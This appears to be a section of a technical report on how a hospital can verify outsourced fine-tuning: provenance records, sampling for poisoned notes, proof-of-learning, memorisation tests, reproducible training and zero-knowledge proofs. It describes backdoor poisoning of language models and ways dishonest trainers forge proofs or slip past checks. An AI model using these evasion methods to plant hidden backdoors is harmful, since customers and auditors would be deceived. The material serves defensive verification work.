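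*AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the NSA and partners in the US, UK, Australia and New Zealand, recommends that whoever revises the data sign the revision. It also recommends a ledger that only allows additions, so that a changed record is stored as a new entry and the old one is kept. Keeping old records can conflict with a duty to erase patient data, and the guidance accepts that organisations may need to delete old material. The hospital can delete a note and its random number but leave the hash in the manifest, because without the number nobody can use the hash to confirm a guess about the note.

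The hospital can log every record at every step, because its four steps would produce about half a million short lines. This is much harder for a developer that processes billions of documents. According to *Toward Temporal Attribution Analytics in Dataflows* (Kosyfaki, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), detailed provenance records can grow faster than the data in systems that process continuous streams. A customer asking about a base model may therefore have to settle for a list of filters, with the number of documents before and after each.

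### Provenance formats

A provider or data supplier may offer its records in one of several standard formats, which differ in what they cover and in who vouches for the information.

| Format | What it records | Who vouches for it |
|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | Why and how the creators made the dataset, what it contains, how they processed it and what it is for | The creators, usually without a signature |
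| Croissant | Files, their structure and licence, in a form that software can read; it can include file hashes | Whoever publishes the dataset, sometimes through the hosting site's software |
| Data & Trust Alliance standards | Where data came from, how the supplier obtained it, and what consent and licence terms allow | The organisation that supplies the data |
| C2PA Content Credentials | Who or what made a media file, and later edits | The holder of the key that signed the file |
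| Apache Sourcelume | A dataset's origin, custody and licence; separately, the datasets behind a model | The producer of the dataset or model |

A datasheet is the best of these for a human reader because it can explain why the creators left something out. But Mahari and colleagues point out that a developer who combines hundreds of datasets can't easily merge hundreds of written documents. Croissant, from the industry consortium MLCommons, suits software better. The Data & Trust Alliance, a group of large companies, designed its standards for businesses that exchange data, so they cover permission in more detail.

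C2PA credentials attach signed information to individual media files, so they would be more useful to the hospital if it were training on scans instead of text. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* also describes how a credential on a model's output can identify the model and include information about its training data and training environment. The NSA guidance warns that a credential does not establish whether the content is true.

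Sourcelume is the newest of the five. The Apache Software Foundation's *The Apache® Software Foundation Announces New Top-Level Projects* (2026) describes it as a layer for signing and publishing metadata that existing standards provide. *Tiny model, full provenance* (Nierbeck and Goodyear, 2026) explains that its developers have since added a record for models. In this record, the model's producer lists the datasets it used, with token counts and shares, and marks the list as complete, partial or undisclosed.

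Nierbeck and Goodyear say that Sourcelume doesn't determine whether licensing claims are true. They argue that publishing claims in a common form makes them easier for others to check. This is right to an extent, because software could quickly find two records that give the same dataset different licences. But when a producer marks its list "complete", that is still the producer's own claim. A signature helps mainly after a false statement is discovered, by showing who made it.

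Another approach is to build the records into the dataset from the start. *Rocky Linux Founder Gregory Kurtzer Launches OpenWALDO* describes a planned collection of licensed training data whose storage system uses each file's hash as its address. Altering a file would change its address, so the old address would not lead to the altered version. The project also plans a bill of materials that tracks the data into trained models. Customers can't yet judge how well this will work.

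### How much a sample can reveal

The hospital will not read all 128,000 notes, so it has to read some of them and infer the rest. Suppose that 250 are poisoned, the number of documents that was enough to plant a backdoor in the study by Souly and colleagues. The formula used earlier for triggers in test notes also gives the approximate chance that *n* randomly chosen notes include at least one poisoned one:

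1 − (1 − 250/128,000)^*n*.

For this to reach 95%, *n* has to be about 1,530, and a sample of that size would contain three poisoned notes on average. At three minutes a note, checking the dataset this way would take 77 hours, or roughly two working weeks, while training on it costs $9.

The reader must also recognise a poisoned note. If the reader notices only some of them, the workload rises quickly:

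| Share of poisoned notes the reader recognises | Notes to read for a 95% chance of catching one | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1,530 | 77 hours |
| Half | 3,070 | 154 hours |
| One in ten | 15,300 | 765 hours |
| None | No number is enough | n/a |

The case in the last row could happen, as Draganov and colleagues' experiments with harmless-looking examples showed. A planted dosing error might also look like an ordinary clinical judgement to anyone but a specialist.

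A clean sample is therefore modest evidence that the dataset is free of poisoned notes. Even if a reader who misses nothing finds no poisoned notes in a sample of 1,530, the dataset could easily contain 100 or 200. Sampling is much better at finding common faults. If 2% of the notes still contain a patient's name, reading 149 of them gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one. The hospital should read at least that many before sending patient data to another company.

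The source list can greatly reduce the amount of reading needed. If the hospital adds the 5,000 web articles and all 250 poisoned items are among them, reading 59 articles gives the same 95% chance. It makes sense to read more from sources that outsiders can edit than from the hospital's own records, although an employee could tamper with those.

Software can search the whole dataset for duplicates, strange strings of characters and phrases that recur in otherwise unrelated notes. The NSA guidance recommends removing duplicates and looking for statistical anomalies. These searches will catch an attacker who uses the same trigger phrase 250 times, but perhaps not one who varies the wording. The guidance also suggests adding clean data to outnumber a small number of poisoned examples, but Souly and colleagues' results with larger clean datasets cast doubt on whether this would work.

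Hashes also let a customer sample a dataset that it isn't allowed to see in full. The supplier first publishes the Merkle root, and the customer then picks record numbers at random. The supplier hands over those records, each with its 544-byte proof. For 1,530 records from a dataset as large as the hospital's, the proofs take up about 830 kilobytes. The supplier can't substitute cleaner records, because they wouldn't match the root. It must publish the root before it learns the record numbers, because otherwise it could clean up those records before computing the root.

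### The handover

Before handing over the notes, the hospital should set aside the ones it will use to test the finished model and give them a separate manifest. Comparing plain hashes of each note in the two sets, without the random numbers, will find any note that appears in both. It won't find near-copies, which are common in clinical records because doctors often paste yesterday's note and change a line. A model trained on near-copies of the test notes would score misleadingly well.

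The provider then receives the notes, the manifest, the random numbers and the log. It recomputes the root from the files it received and signs the result. If the root doesn't match, the two sides find the difference before anyone pays for training. The NSA guidance recommends checking again when the training run opens the data, and abandoning the run if the check fails. The hospital should keep its frozen copy until it stops using the model, unless it has to delete the notes earlier.

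Matching roots show that the provider has the same files the hospital froze, but not that the notes are good or that the hospital had the right to share them. The provider could still sign for the right files and then train on others, so some researchers are developing cryptographic proofs that a training run used the committed data.

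## Checking a training run by repeating parts of it

The most direct way to check the provider's work is to repeat it. An auditor starts from the same base weights, feeds in the same notes in the same order with the same code and settings, and compares the result with the delivered model. Repeating the hospital's entire fine-tuning job would cost about $9. For a large base model, a full repeat could double a bill of millions of dollars, so researchers have looked for ways to repeat only parts of a run.

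If the two sets of weights have the same hash, the stated procedure produces the delivered model. A mismatch is harder to interpret, because two runs that both follow the procedure can end with different weights.

### Why identical settings give different weights

Computers usually store weights as floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of digits. The machine rounds after nearly every operation, so the order in which it adds numbers can affect the result. Suppose a machine keeps three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. Working from left to right, it rounds 100.4 to 100, adds 0.4 and rounds to 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

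Different types of GPU split a long sum differently among their thousands of parallel units before combining the partial results. Srivastava and colleagues trained the same models on three types of NVIDIA GPU with the same software, random seed and deterministic settings. Runs on one type of GPU matched exactly, but runs on different types drifted further apart as training went on. Models that diverge this way can have similar overall accuracy but give very different answers to particular inputs.

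*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes several other causes. Some hardware multiplies and adds in one operation and rounds once, while other hardware rounds twice. Apple's GPUs treat numbers extremely close to zero as zero, but NVIDIA's keep them by default. The same random seed gives different random numbers on different makes of chip. The order of the data can also change, because common data-loading software distributes examples differently when the number of GPUs changes.

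The simplest remedy is for the contract to specify the type and number of GPUs, the software versions and the deterministic settings. An auditor who rents the same set-up then has a good chance of getting an exact match. However, this limits the choice of auditor and stops working once nobody rents out that type of GPU.

### Proof-of-learning

An auditor who can't get an exact match can accept small differences instead. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) proposed such a method in *Proof-of-Learning* so that developers could prove they had done the work of training a model, for instance in an ownership dispute. The same proof would let a customer check a trainer it had hired.

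1. The trainer saves a checkpoint every *k* steps. It also records the settings, which examples each step used and a signature of those examples.
2. The checker measures how far the weights moved between each checkpoint and the next, and picks the largest moves.
3. For each of these segments, the checker loads the earlier checkpoint and repeats the *k* steps with the recorded data.
4. The checker accepts the segment if

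distance(*W′*, *W*) ≤ δ,

where *W* is the trainer's later checkpoint, *W′* is the checker's own result and δ is the tolerance. A common measure of distance is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between corresponding weights.

The hospital's run has 20 segments of 50 steps each. A checker that could repeat only four would choose the four in which the weights changed most. Honest training usually changes the weights a little at a time, but a forger who skips work has to make the same total change in fewer, larger updates.

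The checker also has to know where training began. If the trainer claims to have started from random weights, those weights must pass a statistical test of whether they look random. If it started from an existing model, it must also supply a proof-of-learning for that model, and so on back to a random start. In the hospital's case, the proof for the base model would probably be missing, since few developers publish the checkpoints and data it needs.

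### How trainers can forge a proof

*Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) explains that the tolerance is hard to set because it has to be larger than the differences caused by hardware but far smaller than the distance between separately randomised runs. A forger can exploit whatever error the tolerance allows. The paper reports forgeries that take less computation than earlier ones and argues that proving the method secure would depend on open problems in learning theory.

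The simplest forgery is to claim that training started from the finished weights, which leaves almost no change in the weights to explain. A more careful forger picks starting weights that pass the test for randomness but are close to the finished ones. The forger can also construct training examples whose gradients push the weights in the desired direction.

Proof-of-learning was also meant for a narrower problem than the hospital's. It was intended to make forging a proof take at least as much computation as honest training. That would deter a provider that cheats to save money, but one hiding a backdoor may be willing to use more computation than honest training requires.

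### Proof of training data

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, set a stricter goal. They define a proof of training data as a protocol that lets a trainer convince a checker of which data produced a set of weights. A valid protocol has to meet two conditions:

- If the trainer reports the dataset it really used, the checker accepts with probability at least 1 − *e*₁.
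- If the trainer reports a different dataset, the checker rejects with probability at least 1 − *e*₂, whatever forgery the trainer can feasibly compute.

Both error rates, *e*₁ and *e*₂, must be far below one half. The researchers offer practical tests that make forgery harder, but they don't claim to have met this definition and don't prove that no forgery can pass.

Their first tool takes away the trainer's freedom to choose its random numbers. It calculates the random seed from the data:

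*s* = H(H(*d*₁) ∘ H(*d*₂) ∘ … ∘ H(*d*ₐ) ∘ *r*).

Here H is the hash function, *d*₁ to *d*ₐ are the training examples, ∘ joins values end to end, and *r* is a 32-bit number that the trainer picks so it can run more than one experiment. Public formulas turn the seed into the starting weights and the order of the examples. The last examples in that order are kept out of training as a validation set, which the checker uses for comparison.

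Changing one character of one example changes the seed, which puts the whole dataset in an unrelated order. A forger therefore can't design an example to push the weights in a chosen direction, because the forger doesn't know what the weights will be when training reaches that example.

The hospital starts from the base model's weights, so the seed would mainly set the order of the notes. The hospital already has Merkle root B for its dataset and could use H(B ∘ *r*) as the seed. It should choose *r* itself after both sides have signed the root. Otherwise the provider could try several of the 4.3 billion possible values and keep the order it liked best.

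### Testing what a checkpoint remembers

The second tool checks whether each checkpoint really came from training on the data listed for it. It relies on the tendency of models to do slightly better on examples they have just seen. Choi and colleagues measure this with

*M*(*d*, *W*) = average validation loss − loss on *d*,

where *d* is a training example and *W* is a checkpoint. If a checkpoint has an average loss of 2.0 on validation notes and 1.7 on a particular training note, *M* for that note is 0.3. The score tends to jump just after the model trains on an example and then fade. A note from the hospital's seventh segment should therefore show its largest rise between the sixth and seventh checkpoints.

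To check the order of the data, the checker samples notes from one claimed segment and counts how many had a larger rise than the median training note. If the claimed order were false, about half would, and the probability of 65 or more out of 100 doing so would be about 0.2%.

A similar comparison limits how much data the trainer could have skipped. The checker finds the rise that only 10% of validation notes fall below. Notes that the model really trained on should rarely fall that low. If 1% of the claimed notes do, the share that the trainer skipped is at most about

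1% ÷ 10% = 10%.

Choi and colleagues tested these ideas by training GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, on web text. The run had 18,000 steps of 491,520 tokens each, with a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. On average, memorisation of each segment's data was highest at the checkpoint immediately after that segment. The researchers then simulated four kinds of cheating.

| Forgery | What the researchers did | What exposed it |
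|---|---|---|
| Joining two runs | Switched to a different run after the ninth checkpoint | A sudden jump in the weights, and no memory of the earlier segments |
| Inventing checkpoints | Stopped at the fifth checkpoint and filled in the rest on a straight line to the final weights | No memorisation of the claimed data, although the validation loss looked normal |
| Adding data | Put 50% more web text, or 5% of computer code, into one segment | A larger change in the weights, confirmed by repeating the segment |
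| Leaving out data | Skipped 5%, 50% or 95% of a segment | Too many claimed examples with little sign of memorisation |

The memorisation test did not detect data the researchers had added, because a checker can't test for examples it doesn't know about. Repeating the segment did reveal the additions, so the memorisation test can't replace repeating parts of the run.

The effect also appeared in public checkpoints from the Pythia models. It was clearer in a model with 1 billion weights than in one with 70 million, which is encouraging for larger models. In the smallest model it became faint near the end of training, when the learning rate was low. These models were trained from scratch, so the hospital can't assume that a LoRA adapter would show the same pattern.

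### What the tests cost and miss

The new tests are cheap for a large run because the checker only has to calculate losses, which takes about a third as much work as a training step. In the GPT-2 experiments, the checker needed four such calculations, each on 1% of the data:

4 × 1% × ⅓ ≈ 1.3% of the cost of training.

The 1.3% leaves out any repeated segments. Repeating just one of the 18 segments would add about 5.6%.

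The tests work less well for the hospital's small job. A 1% sample of a GPT-2 segment contained about 4.9 million tokens, but a 1% sample of a hospital segment is 64 notes. If the provider had dropped 2% of the notes, that sample would include only one or two of the dropped ones. Testing every note would solve this, but by the same formula it would take a third more computation than repeating the entire run.

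Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a trainer can add a modest amount of data to a few segments undetected, and that their tests can't find backdoors that need only small additions or small changes to the weights. The 250 poisoned documents in the study by Souly and colleagues would be easy to overlook. A trainer might also hide a suspicious jump by temporarily using a lower learning rate than it reported.

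The method doesn't apply to reinforcement learning either, because the model produces some of its training data during training, so the provider can't hash all the data beforehand. A provider that fine-tuned the hospital's model on doctors' ratings of its answers might need a different check for that stage.

### Making two runs match exactly

If an auditor could reproduce every weight exactly, there would be no tolerance for a forger to exploit. One approach is to calculate with more digits than the final model needs and then round the results. Most hardware differences affect only the last digits, so rounding usually removes them, except when two machines' results fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary.

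Suppose that the provider and the auditor work to four decimal places and round to one. If the provider gets 0.2499 and the auditor gets 0.2501, they round to 0.2 and 0.3, and the two runs start to diverge. In the method of Srivastava and colleagues, the provider records that it rounded down, and the auditor rounds down too.

The provider records which way it rounded only for results near a rounding boundary and marks the others "ignore", because copying the direction every time could create mismatches. For example, if the provider gets 0.3001 and the auditor gets 0.2999, both round to 0.3, but copying the provider's "down" would take the auditor to 0.2.

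The researchers tried this on ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23 million weights, and on GPT-2, which they fine-tuned on Shakespeare. They calculated with 64-bit numbers and rounded to 32 bits. Copying the recorded choices gave exactly the same weights for every pairing of the three GPU types (A40, Titan XP and RTX 2080 Ti), but rounding alone did not.

Their prototype added 20–40% to the trainer's time and 30–70% to the auditor's. Storage is a bigger problem. The log for GPT-2 took about 20 megabytes per step, although the auditor needed only around 20 corrections per step. Each of the hospital's steps contains 250 times as many tokens as one in that experiment. Even if the hospital's model were no larger than GPT-2, the log would take about 5 gigabytes per step and 5 terabytes for the run. The model is far larger, so the method would need a much smaller log to be practical.

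A dishonest provider could also falsify its rounding choices. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this would let it choose only among slightly different versions of an honestly trained model, so it couldn't plant a backdoor of its choice. They leave a full analysis to future work.

### Fixing the order of every calculation

A newer approach makes all hardware add numbers in the same order, so there are no rounding choices to record. *Verde* (2025) introduced a library for this called RepOps and reported about 60% overhead when training a Llama model with 1 billion weights on an A100 GPU.

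Donaghy and colleagues at the AI company Gensyn have since used RepOps to train Open-1B, a language model with 1.61 billion weights, on 400 billion tokens. The run took 29.5 days on 48 GPUs. The researchers published the data, the code, a checkpoint every 100 steps and a hash for every step. Anyone can repeat a step on one ordinary device, including some Apple computers, and should get exactly the same weights. Repeating the full run on one device would take too long, so they hope that many volunteers will each check a few steps.

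Exact matching makes training much slower at this scale. On 48 GPUs, a well-optimised conventional version of the same training processed 5.2 times as many tokens per second as RepOps, not counting the time RepOps spent hashing the model, and about 6.7 times as many when RepOps hashed it at every step, as in the published run. The team also used 8-bit numbers for some calculations to save time, and the training loss ended about 0.2 away from that of a higher-precision version. Open-1B scores lower than a similar model, OLMo 2 1B, on standard tests. The team attributes this to training Open-1B on far fewer tokens.

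For the hospital, even a sevenfold increase would raise the computing cost of its job from $9 to only about $60. If RepOps supports the chosen model, that is a small price for a clear yes or no answer. A large developer would find the same increase much harder to justify.

Donaghy and colleagues say their system guarantees the model was trained exactly as declared. The guarantee depends on people checking the steps, because a published hash is only the trainer's claim until someone reproduces it. At the batch size used for most of the run, training on 400 billion tokens takes roughly 85,000 steps, and a planted example could be in any of them.

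### Finding the disputed step

When an auditor reports a mismatch, the provider may claim that the auditor made the mistake. Srivastava and colleagues adapt a procedure from blockchain research that settles the dispute without a third full run. The provider and the auditor each build a Merkle tree over the hashes of their checkpoints. If the roots differ, they search down the tree for the first checkpoint that differs, taking the left branch whenever its hashes differ and the right branch otherwise.

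This identifies the first checkpoint on which they disagree. The hospital's 20 checkpoints need a tree with only five levels below the root. If checkpoints 1 to 12 match and checkpoint 13 doesn't, the fault lies between steps 600 and 650. A judge or another auditor can then repeat those 50 steps for about 45 cents and see whose result is right.

The auditor has to identify a particular segment instead of making a general accusation, and the provider fails the audit if it does not reveal a requested hash in time. *Verde* uses a similar procedure to settle disagreements between several hired trainers. Under *Verde*, the customer pays at least twice the normal price because at least two trainers do the whole job.

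The procedure works only if honest runs match exactly. With ordinary hardware differences, even two honest parties would disagree at the first checkpoint.

### Comparing several cloud providers

A hospital without its own machines or auditor can check an outsourced training run by paying other cloud providers to repeat part of it. *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (Jia, Wyllie and colleagues, 2025) studies this arrangement. One provider trains the whole model and returns a checkpoint after each segment of the run. For some segments, the customer sends the same starting weights and instructions to other providers and compares all the results.

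The method measures how differently each pair of returned models behaves, so it doesn't need exact matches. It then looks for the group of pairs with the most consistent differences. Honest providers should form that group, because their models differ only through ordinary randomness. If the main provider's model doesn't fit that group, the customer treats that segment as suspicious.

The researchers compare the models' behaviour rather than their weights because a provider that knows how the check works can add a backdoor while keeping its weights close to a clean model's. Their usual measure, Zest, hides parts of some test inputs and records how each model's answers change. The simulated providers could not evade Zest, even when they knew which test inputs it used.

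The main experiment used image classifiers, with eight honest servers and eight malicious ones. Each malicious server inserted its own backdoor. The method identified 99.6% of the malicious servers. The researchers also report success with as few as three servers and with some attacks on language models.

That result assumes that the servers do not collude, that the malicious ones use different backdoors, and that the customer knows the minimum share of honest servers. If two dishonest providers agreed to insert the same backdoor, they could look like the honest group. Collusion would be harder to rule out if providers shared owners or machines.

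The 99.6% applies to segments that the customer chose to replicate. If a provider tampers with one step in a run of *T* steps, and the customer replicates *m* segments of *k* steps, the chance that they include that step is

*m* × *k* ÷ *T*.

For four of the hospital's segments, this is 4 × 50 ÷ 1,000 = 20%. With two additional providers, the replication would take 400 extra training steps and cost less than $4. The bigger drawback is the loss of privacy, because each additional provider would receive 25,600 patient notes. A hospital that has an auditor should probably use the auditor instead, so that only one more organisation sees the notes rather than two.

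### Spotting a lazy provider

Some checks look for signs of fabrication without repeating any training. *VERITRAIN* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhang, 2023) addresses a "lazy" provider that runs fewer passes over the data than the customer paid for and invents the rest. After each pass, the provider sends the weights to a checking program on the same machine. The program runs in a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor isolated from the machine's operator, so the provider can't alter the check.

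VeriTrain uses two tests. The first is a neural network that learns to compress and reconstruct the weight changes of honest runs. It reconstructs copied or randomly generated changes badly, so large errors reveal them. The second test detects changes that are too smooth. Weight changes in real training fluctuate from one pass to the next, but a provider that fakes them by extending a trend with a fitted curve produces too little fluctuation.

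In the experiments, the simulated provider ran 10 passes and faked the other 90. The tests distinguished its records from honest ones on several small models, most of them image classifiers. Zhang and colleagues left out backdoors, reasoning that a lazy provider wouldn't make the effort to plant one.

VeriTrain would be a poor choice for the hospital, whose job makes only one pass over the notes and so gives no series of passes to examine. The tests could use the 20 checkpoints instead, but the checker would first need honest runs of a similar model for comparison. The researchers used ten. Ten runs at $9 each would cost $90, while repeating the provider's run once would give a more reliable answer.

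### How many segments to repeat

A customer that can't repeat everything has to decide how much is enough. Suppose that the hospital's auditor picks four of the 20 segments at random and can reproduce them exactly. If the provider altered one segment, the auditor has a 4 in 20 chance of picking it, or 20%. If it altered ten, the chance of missing all of them is

(10/20) × (9/19) × (8/18) × (7/17) ≈ 4.3%,

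so the auditor will find at least one 95.7% of the time.

| Segments the provider altered | Chance of finding one by repeating 4 | Chance of finding one by repeating 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 50% |
| 2 | 36.8% | 76.3% |
| 8 | 89.8% | Over 99.9% |
| 10 | 95.7% | Over 99.9% |

The row for eight altered segments applies to a provider that stops at step 600 and invents the remaining checkpoints. Repeating four segments, for less than $2, would probably catch this provider. A provider that plants a backdoor may need to alter only one segment, and would probably choose a late one so that little clean training follows. For a 95% chance of finding that segment, the auditor would have to repeat 19 of the 20.

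Spot checks are therefore good at catching a provider that skips a lot of work, but weak protection against a careful saboteur. Repeating the whole run would cost $9, so the hospital should do that instead.

On a larger job, the auditor should repeat the segments with unusually large weight changes, as in proof-of-learning, and some chosen at random. Choi and colleagues recommend the random segments because if a provider added data to every segment, none would stand out. As with a sample of the dataset, the provider must commit to all its checkpoints before it learns which segments the auditor will repeat.

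To restart training from the middle of a run, the auditor needs both the weights and any running averages of past gradients, which most language-model training uses to decide how far to move each weight. Storing two averages per weight, at four bytes each, would add 64 gigabytes to each of the hospital's 16-gigabyte checkpoints. With a LoRA adapter, the extra files are much smaller. An auditor that repeats the run from the beginning doesn't need these files because it computes the averages along the way.

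### Closed base models

The $9 check is possible only if the auditor has the base weights. A hospital that chose an open-weight model can give its auditor the same file the provider started from, along with the notes, code and settings. With a closed model, the hospital can't supply the weights, and an auditor without them can't repeat even the first step. As Srivastava and colleagues point out, only auditors the provider is willing to share the weights with can then do the check.

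A provider may reasonably refuse to send a valuable model to another company. Choi and colleagues suggest that the two sides could use a cluster that both trust and that has no connection to outside networks. The provider would at first give the auditor only hashes, then load the matching weights and data onto the cluster for the check. This is realistic for a government inspecting a major developer, but setting it up would cost far more than the hospital's job.

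The hospital should therefore ask whether parts of the training run can be repeated before it chooses a base model. If only a closed model is good enough and its owner won't show the weights to any auditor, the hospital needs a check that doesn't require seeing them.

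## Proving a training run with cryptography

A provider that won't show its base weights to any auditor could still, in principle, prove that it trained the model as agreed. A zero-knowledge proof of training lets a checker verify that a stated procedure, run on committed data, produced committed weights, without revealing the data or the weights. With some systems, the check takes less than a second. The main obstacle is that producing the proof can take about a thousand times as much computing as the training.

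Cryptographers require three properties of these proofs. An honest provider can almost always produce a proof that the checker accepts. A provider that departed from the procedure has only a negligible chance of getting a proof accepted. The checker learns nothing except that the claim is true. This last property holds if a program without access to the provider's secrets could write messages that no feasible test can distinguish from real proofs.

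VeriLoRA, which proves the training of LoRA adapters, comes closest to meeting the hospital's needs. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes it under its earlier name.

### Turning a training step into equations

A proof of training takes five steps:

1. The provider commits to the notes, the base weights and the settings.
2. It rewrites each training step as equations over whole numbers.
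3. It proves the matrix products with a method called sumcheck, and the other functions by table lookup.
4. It links the proof of each step to the next.
5. The hospital verifies the result.

The hospital already has Merkle root B for its notes. But many provers use special hash functions that are easy to write as equations, so the hospital may have to compute a second root over the same notes.

Provers work with whole numbers because these need no rounding and give the same sum in any order. To convert a decimal, the provider multiplies it by a fixed scale. With a scale of 10,000, a weight of 0.5, a gradient of 0.3 and a learning rate of 0.01 become 5,000, 3,000 and 100. The rule for updating a weight then becomes

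10,000 × (5,000 − new weight) = 100 × 3,000.

The new weight is 4,970, which stands for 0.497. When a division leaves a remainder, the equation includes it, and the provider proves that the remainder is within the allowed range. Without that proof, the provider could hide a false result in the remainder.

### Proving a matrix product

Most of the arithmetic in a training step is matrix multiplication. Suppose the provider has committed to these three matrices and claims that the first two multiply to give the third:

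```
| 1  2 |     | 5  6 |     | 19  22 |
| 3  4 |  ×  | 7  8 |  =  | 43  50 |
```

Each entry on the right is a sum of products, such as 19 = 1 × 5 + 2 × 7. Recalculating every entry would take the checker as long as the original work. Sumcheck tests all the entries together using random numbers.

The checker picks two random numbers, say 2 and 3. It uses the 2 to mix rows and the 3 to mix columns, by the rule

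mixture = (1 − random number) × first + random number × second.

The rows of the first matrix mix to −1 × (1, 2) + 2 × (3, 4) = (5, 6), and the columns of the second mix to −2 × (5, 7) + 3 × (6, 8) = (8, 10). Mixing the third matrix both ways gives 100. If the product is correct, then

5 × 8 + 6 × 10 = 100.

To prove this sum, the provider sends a formula that gives the first term at *t* = 0 and the second at *t* = 1:

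*g*(*t*) = (5 + *t*)(8 + 2*t*) = 40 + 18*t* + 2*t*².

The checker confirms that 40 + 60 = 100, then picks another random number, say 4, and calculates *g*(4) = 144. The provider opens its commitments to show that at *t* = 4 the two factors are 9 and 16. Since 9 × 16 = 144, the checker accepts.

If the provider had changed the 50 to 51, the third matrix would have mixed to 106 instead of 100. The provider would need a false formula that adds up to 106, such as 43 + 18*t* + 2*t*². At *t* = 4 this gives 147, but 9 × 16 is 144. Two different formulas of this kind agree at no more than two values of *t*, and VeriLoRA draws its random numbers from about 2^254 possibilities, so a cheating provider has almost no chance of passing the check.

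Sumcheck saves nothing on a matrix this small. Each entry in the product of two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices is a sum of 4,096 terms. Sumcheck reduces that sum to one final check in 12 rounds, because 2^12 = 4,096.

This simple version would reveal some of the provider's numbers. In practical systems, the provider instead sends commitments to those numbers and proves that the hidden values pass the same checks. The provider also doesn't have to wait for the checker to send random numbers, because it can compute them by hashing everything it has committed to so far. The finished proof is therefore a file that anyone can check later.

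### Proving the other functions by table lookup

Language models also use functions, such as exponentials, that are awkward to write as additions and multiplications. For these, the two sides agree on a public table of correct inputs and outputs, and the provider proves that every pair it used is in the table. VeriLoRA's tables have 65,536 entries. For exponentials it splits each input into five parts with a table for each, since

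e^(*a* + *b*) = e^*a* × e^*b*.

Suppose that each pair has been turned into a single number, that the table contains 3, 4 and 5, and that the provider used 3, 3 and 5. The provider commits to how often it used each entry: 2, 0 and 1. The checker then picks a random number β and tests whether

sum of 1/(β + value used) = sum of count/(β + table entry).

With β = 1, the left side is 1/4 + 1/4 + 1/6 and the right side is 2/4 + 0/5 + 1/6, so both equal 2/3. If the provider had used a 6, which isn't in the table, the two sides would agree for very few values of β.

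### Linking the steps

The weights at the end of one step must be the weights at the start of the next, so each proof refers to the previous step's final commitment. The hospital's run would produce at least 1,000 separate proofs. In some systems, each new proof also shows that the previous one was valid, so the last proof covers the entire run.

The hospital would then check that the proof is valid, that the data commitment matches its notes, that the commitment to the starting weights matches the agreed base model, and that the commitment to the final weights matches the model it received.

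### What proofs cost

*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) presented Kaizen, which links the proofs in this way. The final proof is 1.63 megabytes however long the training lasts. But at Kaizen's speed, it would take 250 hours to prove 1,000 training steps for an image classifier 800 times smaller than the hospital's model. In *SUMMER*, Li and Fan (2025) proved the training of a recurrent network, an older kind of text model, in much less time per step.

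Two newer systems are harder to compare with these. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) reports fast proofs for LoRA adapters. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proves how well a model performs instead of how its developer trained it.

| System | Date | Model | Hardware | Proving time | Verifying time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | 2024 | Image classifier, 10 million weights | Abstract gives none | 15 minutes a step (16 images) | 130 milliseconds for the run |
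| SUMMER | 2025 | Recurrent text model, 12 million weights | Abstract gives none | 70.1 seconds a step | 20 milliseconds for the run |
| VeriLoRA | 2025 | 3 to 13 billion weights | One A100 GPU, 80 GB | 122–249 seconds a step (one example), plus 156–554 seconds for commitments | 1.9–3.7 seconds a step |
| Verifiable Fine-Tuning | 2025 | Size not reported | Two to four 80 GB GPUs | 16.8–31.2 seconds a step | Under 200 milliseconds for the run |
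| zkLLMPoT | October 2026 | 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights; 13 billion | One A100 GPU, 40 GB | 41–59 seconds; 131 seconds (parts of one 512-token test) | Under half a second |

The figures in the Verifiable Fine-Tuning preprint look best for the hospital, but they deserve caution. Xia and colleagues list the model's size as not reported, and without it nobody can calculate the slowdown or estimate the cost for a model with 8 billion weights. They repeated VeriLoRA's measurements using its public code, but did not repeat the preprint's. A hospital offered training based on this system should ask for a demonstration on its own base model.

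### The hospital's bill

Xia and colleagues put VeriLoRA's proving time at about 1,000 times that of an ordinary training step. Proving the hospital's 4.3 GPU-hour run would therefore take about 4,300 GPU-hours, which would cost $8,600 at $2 an hour. One GPU would need about six months, but a hundred could finish in two days, because the provider can prove different steps at the same time once it has saved the weights before and after each step.

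This estimate assumes that the factor of 1,000 holds for steps of 128 notes. Liao and colleagues tested steps with a single example, and gave neither its length nor the time of an ordinary step. Their results alone can't confirm the assumption, but the later measurements by Xia and colleagues provide a rough check. For a model with 7 billion weights, proving one example took 76 seconds at 512 tokens and 253 seconds at 2,048. A note of 1,000 tokens would therefore take about 130 seconds, and the whole run would take

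128,000 × 130 seconds ≈ 4,600 GPU-hours.

This is close to 4,300, if proving time grows in proportion to the number of notes. It might grow slightly more slowly, because about 11.5 seconds of each proof went on opening commitments to the fixed base weights. If the provider did this once per step instead of once per note, the total would fall to about 4,200 hours. But the provider couldn't prove a step's 128,000 tokens together on one GPU, since 2,048 tokens used 40 of its 80 gigabytes of memory. It would have to prove the notes separately and then prove that it combined their gradients correctly, which would take some extra time.

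A slowdown of 1,000 times is a better guide than the 9,000 to 11,100 times given by the same measurements, because those higher ratios probably compare a full proof with only part of a training step. They imply that an ordinary step takes only 8 to 23 milliseconds. For a model of this size, a LoRA step on 512 tokens would take about 46 milliseconds even at the A100's rated peak of 312 trillion operations a second.

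Verification could also be slow, because VeriLoRA doesn't combine its proofs into one. Xia and colleagues measured verification times of 18 to 40 seconds for inputs of 512 to 2,048 tokens. At about 25 seconds a note, the hospital would need nearly 900 hours to verify a run that it could repeat in 4.3 hours. Even at the 2.2 seconds that Liao and colleagues reported, it would need 79 hours. VeriLoRA would therefore need linked proofs like Kaizen's before the hospital could sensibly use it for the whole run.

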